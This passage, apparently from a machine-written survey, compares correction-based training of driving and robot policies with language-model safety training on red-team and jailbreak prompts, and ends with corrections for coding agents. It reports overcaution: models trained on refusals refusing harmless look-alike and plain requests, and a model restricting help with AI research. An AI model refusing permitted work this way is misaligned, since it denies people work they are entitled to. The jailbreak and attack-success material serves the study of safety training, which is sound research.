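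The combined method was safer but slower. Its progress fell from 95% to 75% as the training scenarios became harder, though the 75% figure varied a lot between runs. Its reward penalised danger but not slowness. Driving too slowly on a clear road is worse performance in an ordinary state, even if the car never crashes.

These scenarios are complete clips of human driving, so even the hard ones contain some uneventful moments. Correction data would contain fewer.

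*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used recovery data, tested whether driving models can make ordinary turns at junctions in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. The study retrained 5% of a lane-keeping model's parameters. In one simulator, the share of turns the model completed rose from 19% to 51% after training on driving logs, and to 76% after DAgger training in that simulator.

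They then added recovery data by pushing the car off its line at a turn and labelling the way back. The new policy recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate deviations, compared with 14 for a control policy trained for the same length of time without new data. But when the cars drove by themselves, the new policy was not clearly better than the control at making turns in any of the three simulators.

The policy learned from the recovery data to recover from deviations that the researchers chose, which may differ from the ones it causes itself. Leaving out the DAgger labels, which come from states that the policy reached on its own, lowered the turn completion rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

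On one simulator, doubling the length of further training without adding data raised the share of turns completed by nine percentage points. In Kong and colleagues' study, extra training had the opposite effect. Without a control trained for the same length of time, a researcher could wrongly attribute either change to the corrections.

### When the old data is unavailable

Replay is the most reliable protection in these results, but engineers often can't get the original training data for the model they are adapting. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) generated replay data from the model itself. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's behavior on tasks it could already do. They then trained it on equal amounts of these recordings and new expert demonstrations.

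In simulation, the model began with ten old tasks and learned two new ones, in which it stacked blocks:

| Fine-tuning data | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | – |
| New expert demonstrations | 16.6% | 93% |
| Plus ten of the model's own runs per old task | 70.6% | 98% |
| Plus stored expert data for the old tasks | 85.6% | 97% |

Ten runs per task recovered most of the loss, even though Garg and colleagues didn't remove the failed runs. Using up to 50 runs per task made little difference on average. The extra runs helped on tasks the original model did well and hurt on those it did badly, because the copies also learn the model's mistakes.

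The model's own runs also helped on a real two-armed robot. The original model could not grip objects on that robot, but it moved towards the right container in a quarter of pick-and-place runs. After training on demonstrations of picking up cubes, it never did so. After training on both the demonstrations and its own runs, it moved to the container 90% of the time and completed the task 55% of the time. Success at picking up cubes also rose from 65% to 90%.

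The states in the recordings seem to matter as much as the actions. When the team instead trained a policy on the actions the original model would take in states from an expert's demonstrations, the policy never succeeded. The quality of the runs also matters, because in one experiment with poorly filtered runs, the policy did worse than one trained on expert demonstrations alone.

The new data in this study covered whole tasks, including the beginning, which correction data leaves out. Engineers training on corrections would also need the policy's own runs on the corrected task. A supervised robot's log already contains these runs, and IWR trains on them.

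### How an evaluation can hide the loss

A success rate mixes two abilities: staying out of trouble and getting out of it. Suppose a robot gets into trouble in a fraction t of its runs and recovers in a fraction r of those. Its success rate is

S = (1 − t) + t · r.

If the robot gets into trouble 40% of the time (t) and recovers in 25% of those cases (r), it succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose training on corrections raises r to 70% but makes ordinary behaviour worse, so that t rises to 60%. The success rate rises to 82%, which looks like a clear improvement, although the robot now gets into trouble 50% more often.

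Averages over tasks can hide larger changes on individual tasks. In one of RECALL's runs with old and recovery data, the policy completed one task in 49 of 50 trials after 3,000 training steps and in none after 5,000. The average over all ten tasks fell from 61.6% to 49.6%, which looks like a moderate general decline. In a run with ordinary demonstrations, the policy also temporarily stopped completing one task, so corrections aren't the only possible cause.

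Driving benchmarks have a similar problem. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested for *LaWanle* had the same overall score on one simulator, but the first completed 51% of turns and the second 68%. Most of that score depended on reactions to scripted traffic, so failing a simple turn lowered it only slightly.

Reporting only the best checkpoint can also mislead. RECALL's best policy came from a run with 20 checkpoints, whose overall success ranged from 51.8% to 72.4%. On the five uncorrected tasks, the best checkpoint scored 95.6% and the starting policy 87.6%. But the average over all 20 checkpoints was 88.3%, so most of the apparent gain came from selecting the best one. The gain on the corrected tasks was more robust, since the checkpoints averaged about 43%, up from 32% at the start. The final checkpoints also support the main result, with 69.4% for recovery data and 57.4% for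 ordinary demonstrations.

Choosing the best checkpoint understates the damage from training on recovery data alone. That checkpoint came after only 1,000 steps, and performance collapsed as training continued.

The intervention rate alone is a poor measure of ordinary performance. A car that weaves gently or drives at three quarters of the normal speed may never cause an intervention. The rate can also fall because the overseer has come to trust the policy and waits longer to intervene.

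### Testing ordinary states separately

A better test would run the old and new policies from the same starting points and report the results by type of state:

| Starting point | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start of a task with corrections | Errors in ordinary states of the same task |
| Ordinary start of a task without corrections | Forgetting of other tasks |
| A state where an overseer took over | Recovery |
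| A state just after the overseer handed back control | Ability to continue after a rescue |

Tests that start from ordinary states should also record how often the policy gets into trouble (t), how quickly it finishes the task and how smoothly it moves. The success rate alone would still combine t with how often the policy recovers (r).

Forgetting other tasks and making errors in ordinary states of the same task may need different remedies. A policy that has forgotten other tasks needs practice on them. That practice might not help a policy that can no longer begin a corrected task, because such a policy needs ordinary demonstrations of that task. RECALL's recovery-only policy had both problems, but testing it only on the five uncorrected tasks would have missed its errors on corrected tasks, which were the worse problem.

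Liufu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests normal operation and recovery separately. In simulation, it holds the gripper open for about a second as the robot tries to grasp, so every policy faces the same disturbance. However, the published simulation results give normal performance for an intermediate version of their policy and recovery for the final version. On a real robot, the final version succeeded in 40% of undisturbed trials and 30% of disturbed ones across four tasks, compared with 25% and 20% for the base policy.

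*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for self-driving buses that learns from moments when the safety driver took over. The buses use an updated policy only if it passes tests on both ordinary driving and takeover scenarios. Otherwise, they keep the old one.

Detecting a small drop in performance in ordinary states takes many runs. An engineer would need about 1,140 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 98% to 96% at the usual 5% significance level. CR-DAgger's 20 trials per policy could reveal only very large changes.

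An easier first check is to feed recorded ordinary states to both policies and compare their actions. *RIFAR* (2026) does something similar when a robot learns a new task. It measures how much the policy's actions have changed in situations from earlier tasks, then replays the examples with the largest changes. A changed action may be an improvement, but a large change in a state where the old policy was reliable is a good reason to run the test there first.

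## Does training on red-team prompts and refusals skew language models in the same way?

Largely, yes. Language models that developers train mainly on refusing harmful prompts also start to refuse harmless ones, especially those that look like attacks.

In the comparison with the self-steering car, a language model's prompt is the state and a refusal is the corrective action. Harmless requests are the ordinary states. Some of them look a lot like attacks, such as a long role-play that never asks for anything dangerous, and these correspond to a car that is a little off centre but not in danger. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, and *over-refusal*, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

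### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is one of the cleanest tests of adversarial data, though it studied question answering rather than refusals. The researchers paid people to write five questions about each of a set of short Wikipedia passages, and assigned the writers to groups at random. Some writers saw a model called BERT try to answer each question and earned a bonus whenever it got one wrong. Others wrote questions about the same passages with no model involved.

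The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random sample of questions from the writers who were trying to fool it, and the third a random sample of questions from the ordinary writers. The researchers also combined each set with 23,100 questions from an existing dataset.

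The table shows how often a second model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training, averaged over the test sets in each column:

| Training data | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve varied test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random questions from writers trying to fool BERT | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Existing data alone | 26.7% | 46.6% |
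| Existing data, plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Existing data, plus random questions from those writers | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Existing data, plus ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Training on questions that fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised scores by 8.5 points on adversarial tests and lowered them by about 6 points on varied ones. Replaying old data mostly protected ordinary skill in the robot experiments, but it didn't here. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the existing data lowered the average score on the varied tests from 46.6% to 42.2%, even though two thirds of the training data was old.

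The random selection from the same writers did just as well on the adversarial tests and lost much less on the varied tests. Keeping only the failures therefore made results worse on the varied tests and, for this model, had no visible benefit. The main exception was DROP, which its creators had also collected adversarially. There, both kinds of adversarial data beat ordinary questions by about 10 points or more.

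In validation sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly sampled adversarial ones and only 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this skew arose because BERT was already good at dates, so the writers learned not to ask about them. Similarly, a log of corrections contains few examples of what a policy already does well.

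### Early signs of over-refusal

Two studies from 2023 reported a similar side effect in chatbots. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples to the data for teaching Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. These made up only 3% of the data but made the model substantially safer, with little harm to its scores on standard benchmarks. When the researchers added too many, the model began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

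*XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse safe prompts that share words or phrases with dangerous ones. Several leading models refused many of these prompts. One version of Llama 2 replied that asking how to blow up a balloon was "not meaningful". The study attributes such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words.

Neither result shows how much of the over-refusal comes from adversarial prompts in particular. A more recent experiment tests this with a control.

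### Training only on prompts where the model sometimes fails

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) selected training prompts by how often each one made a model fail. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that use role-play or other framings to get around a model's safety training. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to each prompt 64 times. Three judging programs then classified each reply as harmful or not by vote.

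The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts and always failed on 5. Gupta and colleagues discarded both groups and kept the other 2,388, on which it sometimes failed. For each of these, they picked one of the model's own harmless replies as the answer to learn. This selects data in much the same way as an overseer who takes over only near the edge of the lane, except that the correct response comes from the model itself.

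They ranked these prompts by failure rate and trained on the hardest half, where the model had failed in at least 6 of its 64 replies to each prompt. A second version used a random half of the same prompts, and a control version used an equal number of plain harmless prompts, again with the model's own replies. Two more versions alternated the harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks.

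| Training data | Successful attacks | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
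| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made most attacks fail, but the model then refused about four in five harmless look-alikes and a third of plain harmless requests. The control barely changed how often the model refused plain requests, but it raised refusals of look-alikes by 8 to 10 points. Fine-tuning in general might therefore explain around a sixth of the roughly 60-point rise in the hardest-half version.

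How bad this is depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are attacks and the rest are plain and harmless. Training on the hardest half would prevent about one harmful answer and cause about 2,750 needless refusals. That is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does at least as much damage as all those refusals combined. Instructions for making a weapon might do that much damage, but most harmful answers are much less serious.

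A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, became even more cautious. Attack success fell from 20.1% to about 1%, while refusal rose from 14–22% to 90–94% on look-alikes and from 5.1% to 44–55% on plain prompts. The harmful prompts accounted for only part of the improvement in safety. The control also cut attack success on WildJailbreak, to 11.8%, but slightly raised it on another test of clearly harmful requests.

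Without look-alikes, the random half caused about as much over-refusal as the hardest half, although the model had failed only once in 64 replies on many of the random half's prompts. Choosing the hardest prompts therefore can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that every training prompt was harmful and presumably nearly every reply was a refusal. In the earlier braking example, training on a log split evenly between braking and non-braking raised the chance of braking from 5% to 84%. Training on a log with almost nothing but braking would teach the model to brake in nearly every situation.

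No version trained on the 2,607 prompts that the model always handled safely. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training near failure from the effect of training on refusals in general.

### What harmless look-alikes cost in safety

The versions with and without look-alikes used the same harmful prompts in the same order, so any difference comes from the added harmless half. The look-alikes reduced over-refusal considerably, though it stayed well above its original level. They also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, from 2.1% to 5.1% for the hardest half and from 3.1% to 7.9% for the random half.

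Gupta and colleagues call this drawback small and write that attack success was still well below its original level on all three of their safety tests, but that isn't true of the larger model on WildGuardMix. The original model let through 3.2% of those attacks, compared with 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes and 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes. On that test, adding look-alikes removed nearly all of the safety gain from the hardest half and more than all of the gain from the random half.

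As in the earlier pedestrian example, the mix of training data can make a useful warning sign look uninformative. If half of the jailbreak-like prompts in training are harmless, the model learns that an elaborate role-play is weak evidence that a request is harmful. Among real users, it might be quite good evidence. The right proportion of harmless look-alikes therefore depends on how many jailbreak-like prompts are harmless in actual use, and Gupta and colleagues tried only one proportion.

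When the training data included look-alikes, choosing the hardest prompts improved safety but increased over-refusal. The model trained on the hardest half let through 2.8 points fewer attacks than the one trained on a random half, but refused 11 to 19 points more look-alikes. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models learn finer distinctions from the random half because it also contains easier prompts. The paper lists a single random seed for training, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but an effect of 11 to 19 points on two models probably isn't.

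### Harmless words in harmful prompts

Harmful prompts contain many harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this request may come to associate refusal with creating videos, or even with the words "can you help me". They call these harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

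To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to keep only the harmless content. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then produced versions that were less and less similar to the original, such as a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

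The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had already lost most of its safety training. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before fine-tuning and all of them after training on harmful prompts alone, along with 96% of the least similar versions. When the training also included harmless examples with four times the weight, it refused 71% of the rewritten prompts and 45% of the least similar versions. The decline with distance suggests that refusal spreads outward from the training prompts.

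Their remedy is to use the rewritten prompts as harmless training data, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers:

| Training | Everyday questions refused | School maths problems refused | Difficult look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
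| Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

Training on the small matched set preserved ordinary behaviour far better, but it also let more harmful requests through. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the original level, but in their results for this kind of fine-tuning, refusals were at or above that level for both models on all five benchmarks.

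The maths result is odd because school maths problems have little in common with harmful prompts, and 22,000 ordinary examples should have been enough to teach a model to answer them. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the general examples led to no refusals of maths problems. The failure on maths may therefore come from some detail of the fine-tuning, such as how the two kinds of data were balanced, rather than from refusal triggers. Xue and colleagues also measured refusals crudely, by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

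Difficult look-alikes are better evidence for triggers because the problem persisted under reinforcement learning. The model refused 98% of them after training with general examples and 57% after training with matched ones. In another test, which used ordinary fine-tuning, less closely matched harmless prompts raised the share of everyday questions refused from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 8% to about 4%.

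General examples can keep a model useful for everyday requests without teaching it where harmful requests begin. Similarly, a robot that practises only in the middle of the lane does not learn when a firm correction is necessary. It also needs examples of being slightly off centre, where no firm correction is necessary.

### The wording of the refusal

Refusals also tend to be much more uniform than steering corrections, which vary in size from place to place. A safety dataset may pair hundreds of different prompts with nearly the same apology. A model can fit such data well by learning a single response and a rough rule for when to give it.

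Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the apology itself contributes to over-refusal. They fine-tuned several models on 1,024 general examples and 256 responses to harmful prompts. A typical safety response opens with a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explains why the request is dangerous or illegal. They removed, moved or reworded the statement and kept the reasons as similar as possible. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the safe prompts from XSTest and on two sets of harmful requests:

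| Safety responses in training | Safe prompts answered | AdvBench harmful requests answered | MaliciousInstruct harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, with reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
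| Reasons alone | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal statement raised the share of safe prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%. A model trained this way declines harmful requests by explaining the danger instead of giving instructions. On four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, the average share of harmful answers barely changed, at 20% without the statement and 21% with it.

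The thank-you experiment suggests that the repeated opening causes much of the skew, even when it is polite. If every safety response starts with the same few words, the first word already commits the model to declining, and superficial cues can be enough to produce that word. When responses start with reasons that name the requested act, the model has to use the content of the prompt from the start.

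In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to responses to harmful prompts that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no response contained the statement. When they chose other words, the model answered 88% to 90% of these same prompts. About 50 training responses were enough to make the model associate refusal with one word.

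Refusal triggers and fixed openings are compatible explanations. The words of a harmful prompt serve as the cue, and the repeated apology is an easy response for the model to attach to it. Both remedies worked on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models. None of these studies combined the two remedies.

### How much safety data, and which examples

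Fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary data for a narrow task, such as maths or translation, can cause the opposite problem by weakening its ability to refuse. Engineers often add some safety examples to prevent this, so they have to decide how much of each kind of data to use, as robot engineers do when they mix corrections with ordinary driving.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, used one safety example for every 100 task examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on seven tasks and averaged its attack success rate:

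| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random selection | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made the model far less safe than adding none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy samples.

DataRx looks for examples that would teach the model something it doesn't already do. It first averages the model's internal activations for 100 safe refusals and for 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points in each layer. The refusal score of a prompt and response, d, is then

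R(d) = average over layers of [cos(h(d), C_r) − cos(h(d), C_c)],

where h(d) is the layer's activation at the end of the response, C_r is the reference point for refusals, C_c is the one for harmful answers, and cos measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. For each candidate, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's own response from the score of the dataset's safe response. It keeps the examples with the largest differences. If the model already refuses a prompt, the two scores are close and the example ranks low.

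Like an overseer who intervenes late, DataRx picks states where the policy currently fails. Much of its advantage over random selection, though, comes from considering only refusals of harmful prompts. On BeaverTails, a rival method with the same restriction cut attack success from 59.2% under random selection to 27.9%, which is about 31 of the 45.5 points between random selection and DataRx. The remaining 14 points are better evidence that choosing examples by the model's own weaknesses helps.

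Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data while training the models on school maths. Safer models generally over-refused more on XSTest. Adding safety data didn't always make the models safer. A small amount from Aegis sharply reduced successful attacks, but larger amounts sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. Larger amounts from BeaverTails made the models less safe.

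The shares of 1% here and 3% in the work by Bianchi and colleagues are much smaller than the 20% to 50% that robotics groups use for corrections. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but refusing is probably easier to learn than a delicate recovery with a robot hand, and the models in *DataRx* could already refuse before fine-tuning.

### What frontier developers do now

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the model's output instead of sorting prompts into those it should answer and those it should refuse. Reinforcement learning penalizes responses that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Responses that follow the rules earn a reward for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering safe alternatives.

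The model should therefore answer harmless requests fully, give only safe information when a question has both legitimate and dangerous uses, and refuse clearly harmful requests. Training on refusals alone does not teach a model to answer harmless questions, but this reward does, because a needless refusal scores lower than a good answer. RECAP's penalty for every extra step similarly gave robots a training signal in ordinary states.

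The paper compares GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which found differences in the same direction. These are stronger evidence for the method because the production models differ in many other ways.

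More recent models suggest that developers can train heavily on attacks without making a model refuse more overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. Its training included attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker. When malicious instructions were hidden in web pages or other outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

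Anthropic's results are more mixed. In its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But on security-related coding tasks, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. Gupta and colleagues measured the same trade-off in much smaller models.

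Outside tests of Fable 5 gave some higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its benchmark tasks were rerouted to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

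These figures reflect more than the model's training, because separate programs called classifiers also screen requests to Fable 5, much as an automatic gate determines when a robot should hand over control. Anthropic says the classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but that it still accepts some wrongly blocked requests to keep a wider safety margin. Retraining the model wouldn't remove refusals that come from a classifier, so a developer needs to measure the model's refusals and the classifier's separately.

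Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the test prompts. XSTest and similar tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Such prompts are rare in normal use, so a 50% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a chatbot refuses half of the requests it normally gets. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. To find out how a model handles ordinary requests, a developer also has to test a random sample of them.

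### Where the parallel breaks down

A car's recovery takes several seconds, and each turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees next. With a single prompt, the model replies once and the exchange may end there. A refusal has no equivalent of returning to the middle of the lane and handing back control, so the distinction between early and late corrections largely disappears. A poor turn also leads a car into stranger and stranger situations, whereas a poor reply can lead to stranger prompts only if the user continues the conversation.

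A partial exception occurs within the reply, because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. In one method that Xue and colleagues tested, the training response begins with a few words of agreement and then refuses. This trains the model to make a short recovery by stopping after it has started to comply.

Ordinary states are much easier to cover for a chatbot because there is no path. Developers can take a random sample of real requests, generate several replies to each and grade them all, without waiting for a failure or risking an accident, so ordinary states go unlabelled only if developers choose not to collect the data.

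Red-teamers also search for failures, whereas a safety driver waits for them. A prompt's share of red-team data therefore depends on how attackers search, and dividing by the chance of an intervention can't recover the normal mix of requests. The question-answering study gave a small example of this effect: even a random sample of questions from writers trying to fool BERT differed from ordinary questions.

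However, real attackers also search for a chatbot's failures. If each attempt has an independent 11.5% chance of success, the rate for the original model in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, someone who tries 50 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. At 2.1%, the chance is still about 65%. A car near the edge of its lane faces no opponent who keeps trying until it fails. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to give attacks a large share of training than their frequency among all requests would suggest. In OpenAI's tests with persistent attackers, a defence succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

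The hardest difference to deal with is that almost everyone agrees a car should stay on the road, but people don't always agree on which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and it trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as a potential high risk. The same prompt can call for an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another, so a dataset that leaves out information about the user would contain contradictory examples.

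People disagree about whether some refusals are mistakes. Anthropic restricted how much Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models because it worried about speeding up AI progress. Interconnects' commentary *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this restriction the damaging part of the model's safety story. Anthropic would consider such a refusal correct, while an AI researcher with a legitimate project would consider it over-refusal. More data from ordinary use could show how often this disagreement comes up, but not which response is correct.

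## Should language-model agents be corrected at random points or at failures?

A mixture of corrections at random points and at failures looks most promising, but nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two. In some methods, a stronger model takes over at a random turn, and in others it takes over after a mistake. Both have produced better agents, though usually in experiments that changed several other things at once.

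### Why agents resemble robots

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many turns. At each turn it writes its reasoning and an action, such as a command to search a folder, and sees the result. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent looking up a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed the airport code there, noticed the problem a turn later, and took three more turns to get back to the airline's site. Like a drifting car, it had put itself in a state that competent demonstrations rarely contain.

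The agent's own text is also part of the state, because the model's input at each turn includes the whole history. A wrong theory about a bug therefore remains in the input even if the agent hasn't changed any files.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift on ten software tasks in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They converted the histories of two student models and the expert model they had learned to imitate into vectors, and compared them turn by turn. The gap between students and expert narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Separate samples of the expert's runs stayed close together.

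### A handover at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues let the student (the policy) start a task and have a stronger model, the teacher, finish it. They pick the handover turn at random from 0 to 30. The teacher gets the full history, rewritten in the teacher's usual format, and isn't told that another model wrote the first part. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the teacher then found it and wrote and tested a patch.

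The handover is random so that the corrections cover as many of the student's states as possible. The student trains only on the teacher's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. Lauffer and colleagues also discard runs whose final patch fails the tests and runs with long repetitive loops.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 complete demonstrations by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

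| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Same, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Same, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The student resolved 20 more issues when corrections replaced about a third of the demonstrations, with almost the same number of runs. Lauffer and colleagues report a relative gain over plain imitation of 13% for this student and 14% for a smaller one with 7 billion parameters. In early experiments, mixing corrections and demonstrations worked better than using either alone, as in much of the robotics work.

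Training on the larger student's own turns removed nearly all the gain, while including the smaller student's own turns made no difference. IWR's robot policies, by contrast, benefited from copying their own uncorrected actions. The results may differ because the student here kept control by random draw, not because an overseer found its work acceptable. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the larger student's complete successful runs also made it much worse.

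The timing of the handover had little clear effect. Lauffer and colleagues trained models on three equal sets of corrections, which began at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30. The models resolved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of issues, respectively. The largest difference is eight issues, which could easily be due to chance. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) also found no steady trend in a simulated household. The success rate was 40.0% when the student acted for 10 turns before the handover, 35.6% for 15 turns and 39.0% for 20.

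### DAgger, one turn at a time

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a weighted coin flip before each turn of a run decides whether the student or the teacher acts. As in the original DAgger, the teacher labels every state either way, and the student trains on those labels.

The teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. Even in those last three rounds, the student had only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The data therefore contains many states that follow one or two student turns, but few from late in a failure that the student caused alone. DAgger's original guarantee also depends on phasing the teacher out, which this schedule never does.

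The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Li and colleagues tested them on the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that they could set up:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
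| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One random handover, after which the teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, alternating by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In *on-policy distillation*, the student acts throughout, and the teacher scores each of the student's tokens rather than supplying its own action. The single-handover method resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

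Some of these comparisons are uneven. Reinforcement learning used 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods. Plain imitation had 684 successful teacher runs, while DAgger collected 512 runs in each of its five rounds. But DAgger led when Li and colleagues matched the amount of training data for the smaller student. On 100 of the test issues, it reached 26%, while imitation peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

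A separate measurement supports the idea that DAgger reduces covariate shift. Li and colleagues compared the student's choices with the teacher's in states the student had reached on its own. Under imitation, their measure of disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

The evidence is less clear on how long the teacher should stay in control. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) compared several options on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, starting from the same 12,180 practice runs. Training on the teacher's next turn in each state raised accuracy from 14.25% to 24.88%. Training on the teacher's completions of the task from a sampled state raised it to 30.75%, the opposite of Li and colleagues' ranking. Keeping only completions that passed a check reduced accuracy to 16.50%. The check rejected nearly two thirds of them, including many difficult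 recoveries, and left about a quarter as many training tokens. Lauffer and colleagues' filter may remove difficult recoveries too.

### Corrections placed at mistakes

Early work of this kind dealt with mistakes inside a single answer or a short exchange. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve its first answer to a question. The model gets extra reward for fixing a wrong answer and a penalty for spoiling a right one. The same year, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models on responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests and varied the length of the harmful opening at random, so the switching point was partly random even though the data was based on failures.

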